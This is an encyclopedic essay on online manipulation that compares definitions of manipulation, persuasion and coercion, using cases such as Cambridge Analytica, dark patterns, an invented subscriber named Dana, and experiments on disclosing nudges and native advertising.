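# Online manipulation: hidden influence on decisions, and how it differs from persuasion and coercion

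## The question and the terms it needs

Online manipulation is the use of information technology to influence people's decisions without their noticing. Companies, employers and political campaigns hold detailed records of what people read, buy and post, and use those records to decide what to show to whom, and when. Much of this is harmless. Few people would object when a bookshop recommends a second novel by an author the customer has just finished, even though the shop is trying to influence her. What, then, separates manipulation from ordinary influence?

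Three news stories made the question urgent. In April 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber, the ride-hailing company, was using behavioural science to keep its drivers working. In May an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about advertising to teenagers when they felt insecure, though Facebook denied targeting advertisements this way. In March 2018 Cambridge Analytica, a political services firm, came under scrutiny for using data from tens of millions of Facebook accounts to match political messages to voters' personalities.

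Commentators called all of this manipulation, often without saying what they meant by the word. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defined manipulation as hidden influence, a definition that has shaped much of the later debate. They thought the definition mattered in practice because manipulation is probably worth worrying about if it resembles deception or coercion, but may not be if it resembles persuasion.

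### Influence and persuasion

Influence is the neutral word. It covers any attempt to change what another person thinks, feels or does, for good or ill.

The word "persuasion" has two senses. In the broad sense, persuading someone means changing their mind by any means, including threats. In the narrow sense, it means giving them reasons that they can think over and reject. Susser and colleagues use the narrow sense, and they include incentives that the person can turn down. For example, a car dealership manager who offers her sales team overtime pay for working late is persuading them, but if she leaves them only one acceptable option, she is coercing them.

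Earlier writers on data-driven marketing mostly used "persuasion" in the broad sense. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, described the practices that worried him as a dangerous form of persuasion, and Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, wrote of the "persuasive, manipulative qualities" of techniques built on large data sets. This usage is acceptable English, but most people think well of persuasion, so a writer who starts from the broad sense has to explain how a good thing turns into a bad one. Starting from influence avoids this problem because persuasion and manipulation are then two kinds of influence.

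It is less clear whether "manipulation" is a neutral word. In *Online manipulation*, a survey of the field, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) note that people manipulate sticks and stones, and that scientists manipulate research subjects in experiments approved by an ethics board. Those uses may belong to a different concept. But even when the word describes how one person treats another, it does not always imply wrongdoing. The philosopher Allen Wood gives the example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security guards drag him out, and who may deserve some credit for it. Wood also argues that when someone asks what is wrong with social media, the answer that it can be manipulative seems informative, and that it would be less so if "manipulative" already meant "wrong". Susser and colleagues take the middle position that manipulation always carries a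 harm, but that a large enough benefit can sometimes outweigh it.

### Cognitive biases and choice architecture

A cognitive bias is a mental shortcut that leads people's judgements astray in a predictable direction. In anchoring, for example, a buyer's estimate drifts towards the first price mentioned, so a seller who opens with a high but not outrageous price tends to get a higher offer without having to lie. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, lists this among the ordinary tools of manipulators.

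Biases are useful to an influencer because they are regular. A seller can plan for an error that most buyers make in the same direction, but not for a random one. *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999) reviewed the psychological research and stressed that biases are not confined to uneducated people and do not go away easily with learning.

Choice architecture is the setting in which people choose, including which options they are offered and how those options are arranged and presented. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, using the example of a cafeteria. Customers tend to take the food that is easiest to see and reach, so a manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake will sell more fruit. That rearrangement is a nudge, a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour predictably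 without removing options or changing incentives much. Yeung extends the idea to search engines. A user can look through hundreds of thousands of results but will probably visit only those on the first page or two, so whoever ranks the results has considerable influence over what the user reads.

Defenders of nudging often argue that choice architecture is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The two descriptions are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first, a cognitive bias called a framing effect. Even a surgeon who gives both figures must give one of them first. The entry argues by analogy that this does not entitle her to pick whichever order gets the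 decision she prefers. Passengers on a crowded underground train cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. I think the analogy holds for the narrow point that a particular use of influence still has to be justified, even when some influence is inevitable.

### From hidden persuaders to hypernudges

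Aristotle's *Rhetoric* and Machiavelli's *The Prince* both deal with manipulation, but the word came to mean controlling other people psychologically only much later. Cohen dates the first recorded English use in this sense to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on the word's meaning to the 1970s.

Public worry about hidden commercial influence started before those papers. In 1957 the American journalist Vance Packard published *The Hidden Persuaders* (persuaders in the broad sense), in which he accused advertisers of deliberately studying people's "hidden weaknesses and frailties" and using psychology and psychoanalysis to exploit them. How well these methods worked was a separate question. The best-known experiments of the period, James Vicary's on subliminal advertising, did not hold up to scrutiny, as Calo recounts. Forty years after Packard's book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia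 of Philosophy, Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that some advertising manipulates people but that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells one of his cases. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back and recommend a night's observation, and the clinic admits him. Noggle points out that Smith made the police believe he was a suicide risk, whereas he changed the officer's situation by leaving no workable alternative. Rudinow's own theory leaned towards the second kind of influence. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative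 Actions*, summarises it as manoeuvring a person into a position with very limited options. The 2019 account can count only the influence on the police as manipulation, because Smith had told the officer his plan and so hid nothing about his influence on him.

Two political theorists then made concealment central to the definition of manipulation. Robert Goodin, in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), defined manipulation as power that someone exercises deceptively and against the target's "putative will", meaning the decision the target would otherwise have made. Ware submitted *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981) before learning of Goodin's book. He argued that manipulation requires that the target either does not know or does not understand how the other person is affecting her choices. If a parent sees exactly what a cunning child is doing and gives in anyway, Ware thought it misleading to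 call this manipulation, though the parent may be a victim of moral blackmail.

The legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar came to the subject from product safety. Their colleagues had begun to treat biases as fixed facts about consumers, which regulators could allow for when they designed hazard warnings. Hanson and Kysar replied that if a regulator can word a warning so that people take a risk more seriously, a manufacturer can design its advertising, promotions and prices so that people take it less seriously, and has a financial reason to do so. They called this market manipulation, by which they meant using cognitive biases to shape people's perceptions and, through them, their behaviour. In a companion article of the same year, *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar, 1999), they gathered evidence from petrol stations, supermarkets and, above all, the cigarette industry.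 Their definition does not require concealment. It does not require intent either, because they expected market pressure to produce these practices "whether consciously or not", since a firm that abstains may lose business to its competitors.

Calo, who described market manipulation as "nudging for profit", extended the idea to the targeting of individual consumers. A price of $9.99 works on shoppers in general because they read it as closer to $9 than to $10. A firm with enough data can look for one shopper's particular weak points and reach her at any hour, even when she isn't in the shop. Calo imagined a person trying not to snack between meals who gets a text message from the nearest doughnut shop exactly when he is least likely to resist. Calo thought that firms would learn to trigger such moments as well as find them.

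Yeung's term "hypernudge" describes a nudge that a computer system personalises and keeps revising as it receives new data about the person. The arrangement of food on a cafeteria shelf cannot be adjusted in this way.

### The 2019 definitions

Susser and colleagues combined the two lines of work. The political theorists contributed the idea that the target does not see the influence for what it is, and the lawyers contributed the ideas of exploiting biases and using personal data. Susser and colleagues dropped Goodin's requirement that the target act against her putative will, because a person can be manipulated into doing what she would have done anyway.

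They define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making", and online manipulation as the use of information technology "to covertly influence another person's decision ...". The influencer must intend the influence to be hidden, so an influence that escapes notice by accident does not count. This differs from Hanson and Kysar's account, in which manufacturers could manipulate without meaning to.

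*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), a companion article, defines manipulating people more fully as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. A vulnerability here is any feature of a person's decision-making or circumstances that an influencer can use, such as a common bias, a private fear or an unpaid bill. Targeting means fitting the influence to a particular person or group using data about them.

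The two versions do not quite match. *Online Manipulation* makes hiddenness the only necessary condition and treats targeting as something that makes manipulation worse. Read literally, the companion article would exclude a hidden influence that works on everyone alike. Yet the same article calls the cafeteria arrangement "plausibly manipulative", although every customer faces the same shelf. It seems fairest to take hiddenness as the core of both versions.

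The two papers also describe hiddenness differently. In *Online Manipulation*, influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it or if the influencer has undermined her ability to become aware of it. In the companion article, it is hidden only if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it if she tried to understand her decision. Noggle and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both quote this second, stricter wording.

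Hidden influence manipulates someone only if it affects their decision, just as a lie deceives someone only if they end up with a false belief. Outsiders can rarely establish that an advertiser's hidden influence affected a teenager's decision. Susser and colleagues therefore speak mostly of manipulative practices, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they do so in a given case. This lets them judge a company by what it did, without measuring the effect on each user.

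Susser and colleagues use the word "online" broadly. People carry smartphones into shops and workplaces, and the buildings contain connected sensors, so online manipulation can happen outside a web browser. They say that "digital manipulation" would have served just as well.

Two other uses of the word fall outside these definitions. One concerns media and institutions, as when people say that internet trolls working for the Russian government tried to manipulate the American media during the 2016 election. Such campaigns usually aim at voters in the end, and the definitions apply when they covertly steer an individual's decision. But someone can manipulate an institution without influencing anyone's decision. Noggle gives the example of gerrymandering, in which a party redraws electoral districts so that the same votes produce a different result.

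The other use comes from the philosophy of free will. In a typical example, a neuroscientist or a supernatural being reprograms nearly all of a person's beliefs, desires and values, and philosophers ask whether living in a deterministic universe would be any different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation, to distinguish it from the ordinary kind. An advertiser who targets a teenager when she feels low leaves nearly all of her beliefs, desires and values unchanged. Few philosophers have explored whether ordinary manipulation also makes a person a little less free, or a little less responsible for what she does.

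## How persuasion, coercion and manipulation act on a decision

Someone can try to change another person's decision by changing that person's options or how they understand them. A shop changes a customer's options when it cuts the price of its boots, and changes the customer's understanding of them when it explains why its boots last longer. Susser and colleagues call these the two levers of influence and illustrate them with a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work longer hours.

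She first argues that shoppers stay out later on long summer evenings, so anyone who works late has a better chance of earning commission. The argument makes working late look more attractive without changing the team's options. If it fails, she can offer overtime pay, which does change the options. Both moves are persuasion, because she makes them openly and any salesperson can still decide that an evening at home is worth more.

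Next she threatens to dismiss anyone who goes home on time. Like the overtime pay, the threat openly changes the salespeople's options. It is coercion because it leaves them so little choice.

Susser and colleagues borrow two descriptions of that difference. Rudinow wrote of irresistible incentives, which a person could turn down only through "heroism, madness, or something similarly extraordinary". Wood wrote that coercion removes every acceptable alternative. Whether the threat of dismissal does this depends on the salesperson's circumstances, not only on how she feels about it. She can ignore the threat if she has another job lined up, but may not be able to otherwise. Wood thinks there is sometimes an objective fact about which alternatives are acceptable to a given person.

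Two cases from Cohen show that the two descriptions can give different answers, although Susser and colleagues treat them as slightly different ways of making the same point. In one, a gang member stops you in an alley and threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. In the other, a rich man makes you a genuine offer of a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to resist than the threat, and many people would think it mad to refuse. The rich man is therefore coercing you by Rudinow's description, but not by Wood's, because keeping your shoes is a perfectly acceptable alternative. Wood's description gives the better answer, since, as Cohen notes, we would normally treat your consent to the rich man as valid and your consent to the gang member as invalid. The difference matters in practice because, as Kiener explains in *Coercion*, a patient who agrees to a medical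 procedure under coercion has not validly consented, and someone who damages property under coercion normally deserves less blame, or none.

### What the coerced person knows

Coercion takes away a person's choice but relies on her ability to decide. The salesperson gives in because she understands the manager's threat and sees that her other options are worse. If she could not understand the threat, it would be useless. However strong the coercion, the person under threat still decides whether to comply, and people sometimes defy threats. Susser and colleagues mention the Germans who refused, under threat of death, to give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis.

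A coerced person can easily explain afterwards that she did the only thing she could. A manipulated person may not fully understand why she acted as she did, or whether she was serving her own ends or someone else's. Susser and colleagues write that people feel used after coercion and played when they discover manipulation. In their companion article, they add that a coerced person is angry about the constraints, whereas a manipulated person had no constraints to be angry about.

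Manipulation rarely takes over a decision completely. Susser and colleagues think this is why many people believe it involves less control than coercion, and why they nearly always excuse coerced acts but only sometimes excuse manipulated ones. Susser and colleagues think the two threaten a person's capacity to choose in different ways, and do not conclude that either is the greater wrong.

Susser and colleagues also disagree with Wood about what manipulation damages. Wood thinks that it bypasses or undermines rational decision-making, while they focus on awareness. In their view, someone who knowingly gives in to a foolish temptation has not been manipulated. A person can also reason faultlessly and still be manipulated if someone has tampered with what she is reasoning from.

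### Deception, and true statements that manipulate

Suppose the dealership manager announces that she will dismiss anyone who refuses to work late, but she has no authority to do so. The salespeople hear the same words as before and reason in the same way, but they could go home on time and keep their jobs. She has changed only their understanding of their options, not the options themselves. Susser and colleagues class the bluff as deception in the service of manipulation. The salespeople know that she is influencing them but are wrong about how.

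The bluff complicates the idea that a coerced person can explain afterwards why she complied. A salesperson who believed the bluff will also sincerely say that she had no choice. Unlike a coerced person, though, she will see that her explanation was wrong once she learns what powers the manager really had.

Susser and colleagues treat a convincing fake gun like the manager's empty threat, so on their account a robber with a toy pistol manipulates the cashier but does not, strictly, coerce her. Most people would say that he does coerce her. Judging the cashier's alternatives by what she has reason to believe would make the robbery coercion, but it would make the manager's threat coercion too.

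Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. According to the 2019 account, nearly all deception is also manipulation, because a false belief usually affects a decision without the person realising it. In the companion article's example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house lies that a mother is coming to visit. The partner's decision to clean is entirely rational, given the lie. Susser and colleagues do not say which deceptions are not manipulation, but a lie that affects nobody's decision would be one, since their definition of manipulation requires an influence on decision-making.

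Cohen thinks there are more exceptions. In one of his cases, a passer-by asks Smith, who is in a foul mood, whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows that it does but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation, and the passer-by walks on. Cohen denies that this is manipulation, because Smith gave no thought to how the passer-by's mind works and had no role for him in any scheme. The 2019 definition seems to count it as manipulation, since Smith intentionally and covertly influenced what the passer-by did next. Calling this manipulation stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. The problem matters less for online manipulation, where the companies have usually studied the people they are trying to influence.

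However, manipulation does not require deception. Cohen cites research on people who asked to go ahead of someone else at a photocopier. They succeeded more often when they gave a reason, and "because I have to make some copies" worked just as well as saying they were in a rush, even though it explains nothing. Someone who deliberately uses an empty reason like this is manipulating the other person without lying.

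People can also manipulate others with facts that are true but irrelevant. In a case from *Manipulative Actions*, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to spend the holidays with. Jack knows that Jill is worried about lay-offs at work, so he brings them up, hoping that her anxiety will let him bully her into agreeing. The lay-offs are a real possibility, but they have nothing to do with the holidays. On the 2019 account, this would be manipulation only if Jill didn't realize what Jack was trying to do.

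Even a true statement can deceive. Cohen imagines someone who is asked whether Nicky is at home and replies that she is not home on Wednesdays. The reply is true, but it isn't Wednesday, and the speaker knows that the questioner thinks it is. A regulator who checked a company's messages only for false sentences would miss this kind of deception, as well as Jack's kind of manipulation.

### A subscriber tries to cancel

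The following example is invented. Dana runs a small repair shop and pays $15 a month to an online company that stores her invoices. She wants to save the money, so she opens the cancellation page.

In the persuasive version, the company tells her that it will add automatic tax forms next month and offers her three months at half price. She can cancel with one click on a button below the offer, and she can download all her invoices before she goes. The company has openly given her an argument and an incentive, and she can turn them down.

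In the coercive version, the company has switched off downloads and warns Dana that it will delete her invoices as soon as she cancels. The tax office wants to see them next week. Dana keeps paying and knows exactly why. The warning coerces her because she has no other copy. If she had a backup, she would have an acceptable alternative to paying, and the same warning would not be coercive.

In the deceptive version, Dana reads the same warning and again has no other copy of the invoices. But the company keeps them for 90 days after a customer leaves and sends them to anyone who asks. The verdict changes because the threat is empty. Dana does have an acceptable alternative, but the company has hidden it from her, so this is manipulation by deception.

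In the last version, the company tells Dana nothing false, and she knows that downloads work. But the company knows from its records that she often reads its help pages about tax inspections late at night, and that customers like her tend to abandon a cancellation when reminded of an inspection. When she opens the page, the software therefore displays a true statement at the top that the tax office can ask for invoices from several years back. This is irrelevant to her decision because she can take the invoices with her. She feels uneasy and closes the page without quite knowing why.

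This is manipulation without deception. It is manipulation because Dana doesn't know why she is seeing that sentence. If the company had added a note explaining that it shows the reminder to customers who worry about inspections because it makes them more likely to stay, she could have taken that into account and ignored the reminder. The reminder would then have been a poor attempt at persuasion.

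### Is manipulation medium pressure?

Another approach puts the three kinds of influence on a single scale. Persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts the most, and manipulation falls in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. They describe a doctor who has made clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden and her co-authors count such cases as manipulation.

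The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew up a longer scale, which runs down from outright compulsion through coercion, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. He placed the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation and persuasion.

The doctor's pressure counts as manipulation on the scale but not on the 2019 account, because the patient can recognize it as pressure.

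Michael Klenk makes two objections to the scale in Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024), which places manipulation between persuasion and coercion. The first is that writers disagree about what both "persuasion" and "coercion" mean, so it is hard to say what lies between them. The second is that much of what lies between them is not manipulation. For example, someone who dresses up for a job interview is neither giving the interviewer reasons nor threatening her, but few people would call this manipulative.

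Susser and colleagues have less trouble with the moving ends because they say which sense of persuasion they mean, but they still have to decide which alternatives count as acceptable. They can also explain why dressing well for an interview isn't manipulation, since interviewers know that applicants dress for the occasion and the influence isn't hidden.

Klenk's example of a subscription that is hard to cancel is more difficult for Susser and colleagues. He classes it as a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users towards choices that serve the provider and may harm the user. He says such a design exploits users' habits and unreflective decisions without giving them reasons, deceiving them or restricting their options enough for coercion. Dana, a hypothetical subscriber, has to click through nine screens and then telephone during office hours. She gives up, and she knows why. On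 the pressure scale, this looks like clear manipulation. On the 2019 account, it is manipulation only if the company hides something about the process. Susser and colleagues might have to call it persuasion, an odd word for wearing someone down, because the hassle is an open disincentive that she could have resisted.

Cohen also objects to the scale because many manipulations involve no pressure. If I want you to choose one of several options, and I mention it first because I know that order affects what people choose, I am not pressing you to do anything. When there is pressure, its strength is a poor guide to whether the influence is coercive. The million-dollar offer can exert more pressure than the threat of a beating. If a girl a teenager has a crush on tells him "If you do X, I'll think you're really cool!", he may find that harder to resist than a warning that he risks arrest, even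 though the warning illustrates the coercive force of the state. The scale also needs a point at which manipulation ends and coercion begins. Some writers put it where the pressure becomes irresistible and others where responsibility shifts to the influencer, and Cohen sees no reason to expect these to be the same point.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most defenders of the scale claimed only that some manipulation consists of pressure. The example about the order of options is consistent with that weaker claim, because it could be manipulation of another kind. But Cohen's other examples still count against using the amount of pressure to tell manipulation from coercion.

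### Changing a person's mind or changing their situation

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" and instead perverts the way she reaches decisions.

Rudinow's malingerer made the police believe he was suicidal, but he influenced the clinic's admitting officer by changing her situation rather than her beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, she is not fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the police's request.

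Philosophers disagree about whether the malingerer manipulated the admitting officer. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle prefers to call what he did "maneuvering", which he compares to herding cattle, and he compares manipulation to riding a horse. Claudia Mills also reserves the word "manipulation" for some of the influences that work on a person's mind. By contrast, the political scientist William Riker's book *The Art of Political Manipulation* is about what he called "structuring the world so you can win", through tactics such as strategic voting and poison-pill amendments. The malingerer's treatment of the officer looks most like coercion by the standards of the dealership example, because he left her no acceptable way to keep him out.

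The line between influencing a person's mind and changing their situation is not always easy to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Iago, who drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. Iago moves only an object, but he does it to influence Othello's mind. A man who threatens to end a friendship unless his friend does as he wants removes an option, since she can no longer refuse him and keep the friendship. Yet his threat seems to interfere with her psychology at least as directly as the handkerchief did with Othello's.

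Susser and colleagues argue that the distinction has limits online, where manipulators often change a person's options in order to interfere with how she decides. Suppose Dana is comparing the company's $15 plan with a basic plan at $5. The company adds a $14 plan with far fewer features than the $15 one, and doesn't expect anyone to buy it. Cohen lists this among the ordinary techniques of manipulation, in which a seller puts an inferior item next to the one it is promoting to make the promoted item look better. The company has given Dana another option, but only to change how she compares the other two. Unlike a printed price list, a website can also offer the extra plan to only some customers.

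What the malingerer did to the police still differs from what he did to the admitting officer. But investigators cannot identify manipulation just by asking whether a company changed a customer's options or her understanding of them, because adding one plan to a page can do both. On the 2019 account, they have to ask whether Dana could tell what the extra plan was for.

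## What makes an influence hidden

Susser and colleagues call an influence hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand her own decision. The company has not hidden the purpose of the extra plan if Dana misses it because she is in a hurry but would see it after a minute's thought. If the only explanation is on page 40 of the terms of service, the purpose is hidden, because she could find it but not easily.

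Someone can also hide their influence by violating assumptions that are usually reliable. Nobody can investigate everything relevant to a choice, so people take a lot for granted, for instance that a friend who recommends a dentist isn't earning a commission. A friend who secretly earns one hides her influence even from careful people.

### What an influencer can hide

Someone trying to influence a person can hide the influence itself, who is behind it, what it is for, how it works on the mind, or why it reaches that person at that moment. When Dana tried to cancel her subscription, the company showed her a reminder about tax inspections. She could see the reminder and knew who had written it, but she did not know that it was there to stop her cancelling, that it worked by making her anxious, or that the company had picked it because of what she reads late at night.

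*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), a review of experiments that tell people about nudges, gives a similar list but adds the reasons for promoting the purpose and for choosing a nudge over some other measure. Michaelsen argues that, to prevent manipulation, it matters most that people know someone is trying to influence their choice and in which direction.

In the 2019 account, whether an influence is hidden also depends largely on whether people understand its purpose. The state of Minnesota once told its citizens that 90% of Minnesotans pay their taxes, hoping that the other 10% would follow. Although the statement was true, Susser and colleagues call it plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because readers may not have realised what it was for. They don't have this worry about nutrition labels, because shoppers understand why those are on the packet.

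Some philosophers go further and define manipulation entirely by hidden intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Radim Belohrad, who thinks a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones, and Gregory Whitfield, who thinks a manipulator uses methods that obscure her intentions and let her deny them. On these views, Dana could know that the company is trying to influence her and still be manipulated.

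On the 2019 account, hidden targeting can also be enough to make an influence hidden. A teenager who sees an advertisement for a diet product usually knows that it is an advertisement, who is selling the product and what the seller wants. But if the seller chose that moment because she had just posted something unhappy, she is unlikely to know why she is seeing it now.

### The martini cases

Susser and colleagues defend their test with two stories about a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, her friends want to drink without feeling like drunks, so they keep putting fine martinis in front of her until she has one. In the second, different friends hear that she plans to spend the evening drinking. They know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol on Facebook and Twitter, expecting her to see them. She reads them, suspects nothing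 and decides not to drink.

According to Susser and colleagues, only the friends who posted the articles manipulated her. The woman with the martinis in front of her knows what her friends are doing as she decides. She can weigh their influence or resist it, and even if she struggles and gives in, the choice is still hers. The woman who reads the articles believes that nobody else influenced her decision, and would feel manipulated if she learned why the articles had appeared. She was manipulated even though she made the better choice by her own standards, so manipulation cannot simply mean getting people to decide badly.

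The two stories also differ in how they influence her, since the martinis appeal to a craving and the articles supply relevant facts. To change only the secrecy, suppose the friends hand her the same articles and say they are worried about her plans for the evening. Susser and colleagues would have to call this persuasion, although the facts are the same and she may draw the same conclusion from them.

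This comparison supports their claim that secrecy matters, but it also suggests that they overstate its effect. They say that the woman would realise she "had been motivated by someone else's reasons". But she was already worried about her weight, and the calories are a good reason for her not to drink. Her friends secretly controlled which of her reasons she had in mind that evening. If she had known, she could have asked what they had left out. This is a smaller loss than acting on someone else's reasons, but a company can impose it on millions of people without telling any of them anything false.

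### Sunstein's objection and the cigarette warnings

Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, agrees that manipulation is usually hidden but thinks hiddenness is too hard to specify to serve as a definition, because it is unclear what an influencer has to reveal. He asks whether a government that orders graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychological mechanisms that make them effective. If it must, nearly all public health campaigns would count as manipulative. He instead defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation.

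Susser and colleagues reply that smokers do not need to understand the psychology behind the warnings. The average person can guess that health officials want people to smoke less, and that the warnings work partly by informing smokers and partly by frightening and disgusting them. This rough understanding is enough for a smoker to decide how much notice to take.

Susser and colleagues then suppose the public learns that the alcohol lobby paid officials to put the warnings on the packets, hoping to drive people from smoking towards drinking. The packets look the same and frighten smokers in the same way, but the public's reasonable assumption about who was behind the warnings, and why, has turned out to be false. Susser and colleagues say the public would rightly feel manipulated.

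The example answers Sunstein's question about mechanisms, but the test still requires judgement, because someone has to decide which assumptions people are entitled to make. Those assumptions also differ between people and change over time. An adult who works in marketing may guess at once why an advertisement has appeared, while a fourteen-year-old may not. If everyone came to expect lobbyists behind every health warning, the alcohol lobby's scheme would probably be less well hidden, since people who expect a trick can allow for it. But general suspicion helps less than specific knowledge, because someone who knows that companies target their advertisements may still have no idea what prompted the one on her screen.

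Susser and colleagues also turn the charge of vagueness against Sunstein. He accepts that hidden manipulation might be justified in extreme circumstances, such as stopping a kidnapping. But if the police are right to trick the kidnapper, they have presumably engaged his capacity for deliberation as much as they should, which seems to mean they have engaged it "sufficiently". By Sunstein's definition, they would then not be manipulating him. Susser and colleagues would say that the police do manipulate him, and that the benefit outweighs the harm. Sunstein could answer that "sufficiently" refers to a standard for ordinary dealings between people, which the police have good reason not to meet, but he would then need to say what that standard is.

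### Attempts, successes and intentions

Philosophers call manipulation a success concept, because an attempt counts only if it affects the target's decision. Evidence of that effect is often impossible to get, since nobody can observe what a teenager would have done without seeing a particular advertisement. Susser and colleagues therefore judge manipulative practices instead, by the effects a reasonable person should expect them to have. People condemn drunk driving on similar grounds, whether or not the driver crashes.

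An attempt at manipulation can also fail because the target notices it. Susser and colleagues suspect that when someone seems to manipulate openly, for example with an obvious guilt trip, they have usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. On their view, a person who often does this is manipulative because she keeps trying to manipulate, but she has not manipulated anyone who noticed. Critics reply that some guilt trips work even when the target recognizes them.

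The hiding must also be deliberate. A bakery's ventilation might happen to blow the smell of bread into the street, making passers-by hungry so that they buy rolls without knowing why. Another bakery's owner might install a concealed machine that releases an artificial bread smell. The effect on customers could be identical, but on the 2019 account only the owner with the machine could be manipulating them. Susser and colleagues argue that people know some causes of their experience lie outside their awareness, but do not expect, and should not have to expect, someone to secretly interfere with their decisions. Susser and colleagues compare living with such interference to living on the set of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who does not know that his whole world is a television production.

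The requirement that an influence be hidden intentionally fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a manipulative practice, which depends on what a reasonable person should expect. A careless company can fail to foresee what it should have, but if it never considered whether its customers would notice an influence, it did not intend to hide it. The two ideas are compatible if foresight concerns only the effect on people's decisions. An investigator would then not have to show that the influence worked, but would still need evidence that somebody meant to hide it, such as a design document or an internal email. Such evidence may be especially hard to find when software chose the message.

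### Does awareness give control back?

All of this assumes that awareness makes a difference. Susser and colleagues say that a person who knows about an attempt to influence her can treat it like any other factor in her decision. She can reflect on it, allow for it and mention it when she explains her choice. If they are right, telling people about an influence should give them back some control.

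People who learn of a hidden influence will not necessarily choose differently, though many writers have expected them to. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges "work best in the dark". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another philosopher, Alan Strudler, thinks it is enough for manipulation that someone changes a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. An experimenter can test for this by telling people about the chain and seeing whether it still works. Under the 2019 account, though, an influence can be hidden even from someone who would have done the same thing had she known about it.

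### Telling people about a default

Most of these experiments use defaults. A default is the option that takes effect unless the person chooses another, such as a box that is already ticked. Researchers typically give everyone the same default and tell only some participants that it is there to influence them.

Michaelsen found that disclosing a default rarely made it less effective. Among the default experiments with real consequences, only one reported a drop. Its participants could give some of a 50-cent bonus to charity, and the share who gave fell from 62% to 50% when the researchers disclosed the nudge. The others found no significant reduction, and a few found that at least one version of the disclosure made people more likely to accept the default. *Nudging* (2023), an experiment with 623 participants, also found that more people kept the default when they knew about it, but only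 among those who took their time to decide.

Michaelsen points out that few of the researchers whose results seem to contradict Bovens confirmed that participants had become aware of anything. In several studies, about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the message. Many participants who received no message noticed the default anyway. In one experiment, 71% of the students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out, and most of them recognised it as an attempt to influence them.

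In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, which Michaelsen describes, about a third of participants noticed without help that the researchers had preselected an option, and almost 60% did when a message pointed it out. If noticing a default cancelled its effect completely, the default would still work on about two thirds of the people without the message and about two fifths of those with it. The message would therefore reduce the average effect by roughly 40%, which a small experiment could easily miss.

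The message can also put pressure on people. In most of the experiments with real consequences, the researchers set the default and benefited when people accepted it, often by getting them to answer extra questions without pay. One message told participants that by going along they would "guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Many participants came from online panels, where they depend on researchers to approve their work, so some may well have read the message as a request.

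Most of the choices also had low stakes. An exception was an experiment by Bruns and colleagues, in which a default nudged participants to give away €8 of a €10 fee, but disclosure made no significant difference there either. An experiment by Steffel and colleagues about furnishing an imaginary apartment may be more telling. Disclosure made people less likely to accept luxury extras but not environmentally friendly ones. Michaelsen suspects that people's reactions depend largely on whether the nudge fits their own values and interests. If so, research on charity and healthy snacks is a poor guide to how people react when a shop discloses a default that serves only the shop.

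### Advertising that readers do not recognise

Disclosure cannot help people who overlook it. Native advertising, for example, is paid content designed to look like the articles around it. In an experiment that tested different disclosure designs on 800 American adults, fewer than one in ten recognised a piece of sponsored news as advertising.

The design of a disclosure makes some difference to whether readers notice it. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* reports that readers were significantly more likely to recognise native advertising when the disclosure used explicit language and stood out visually. In another study, Bartosz Wojdynski found that readers were most likely to notice a disclosure in the middle of the page, but most publishers put theirs at the top.

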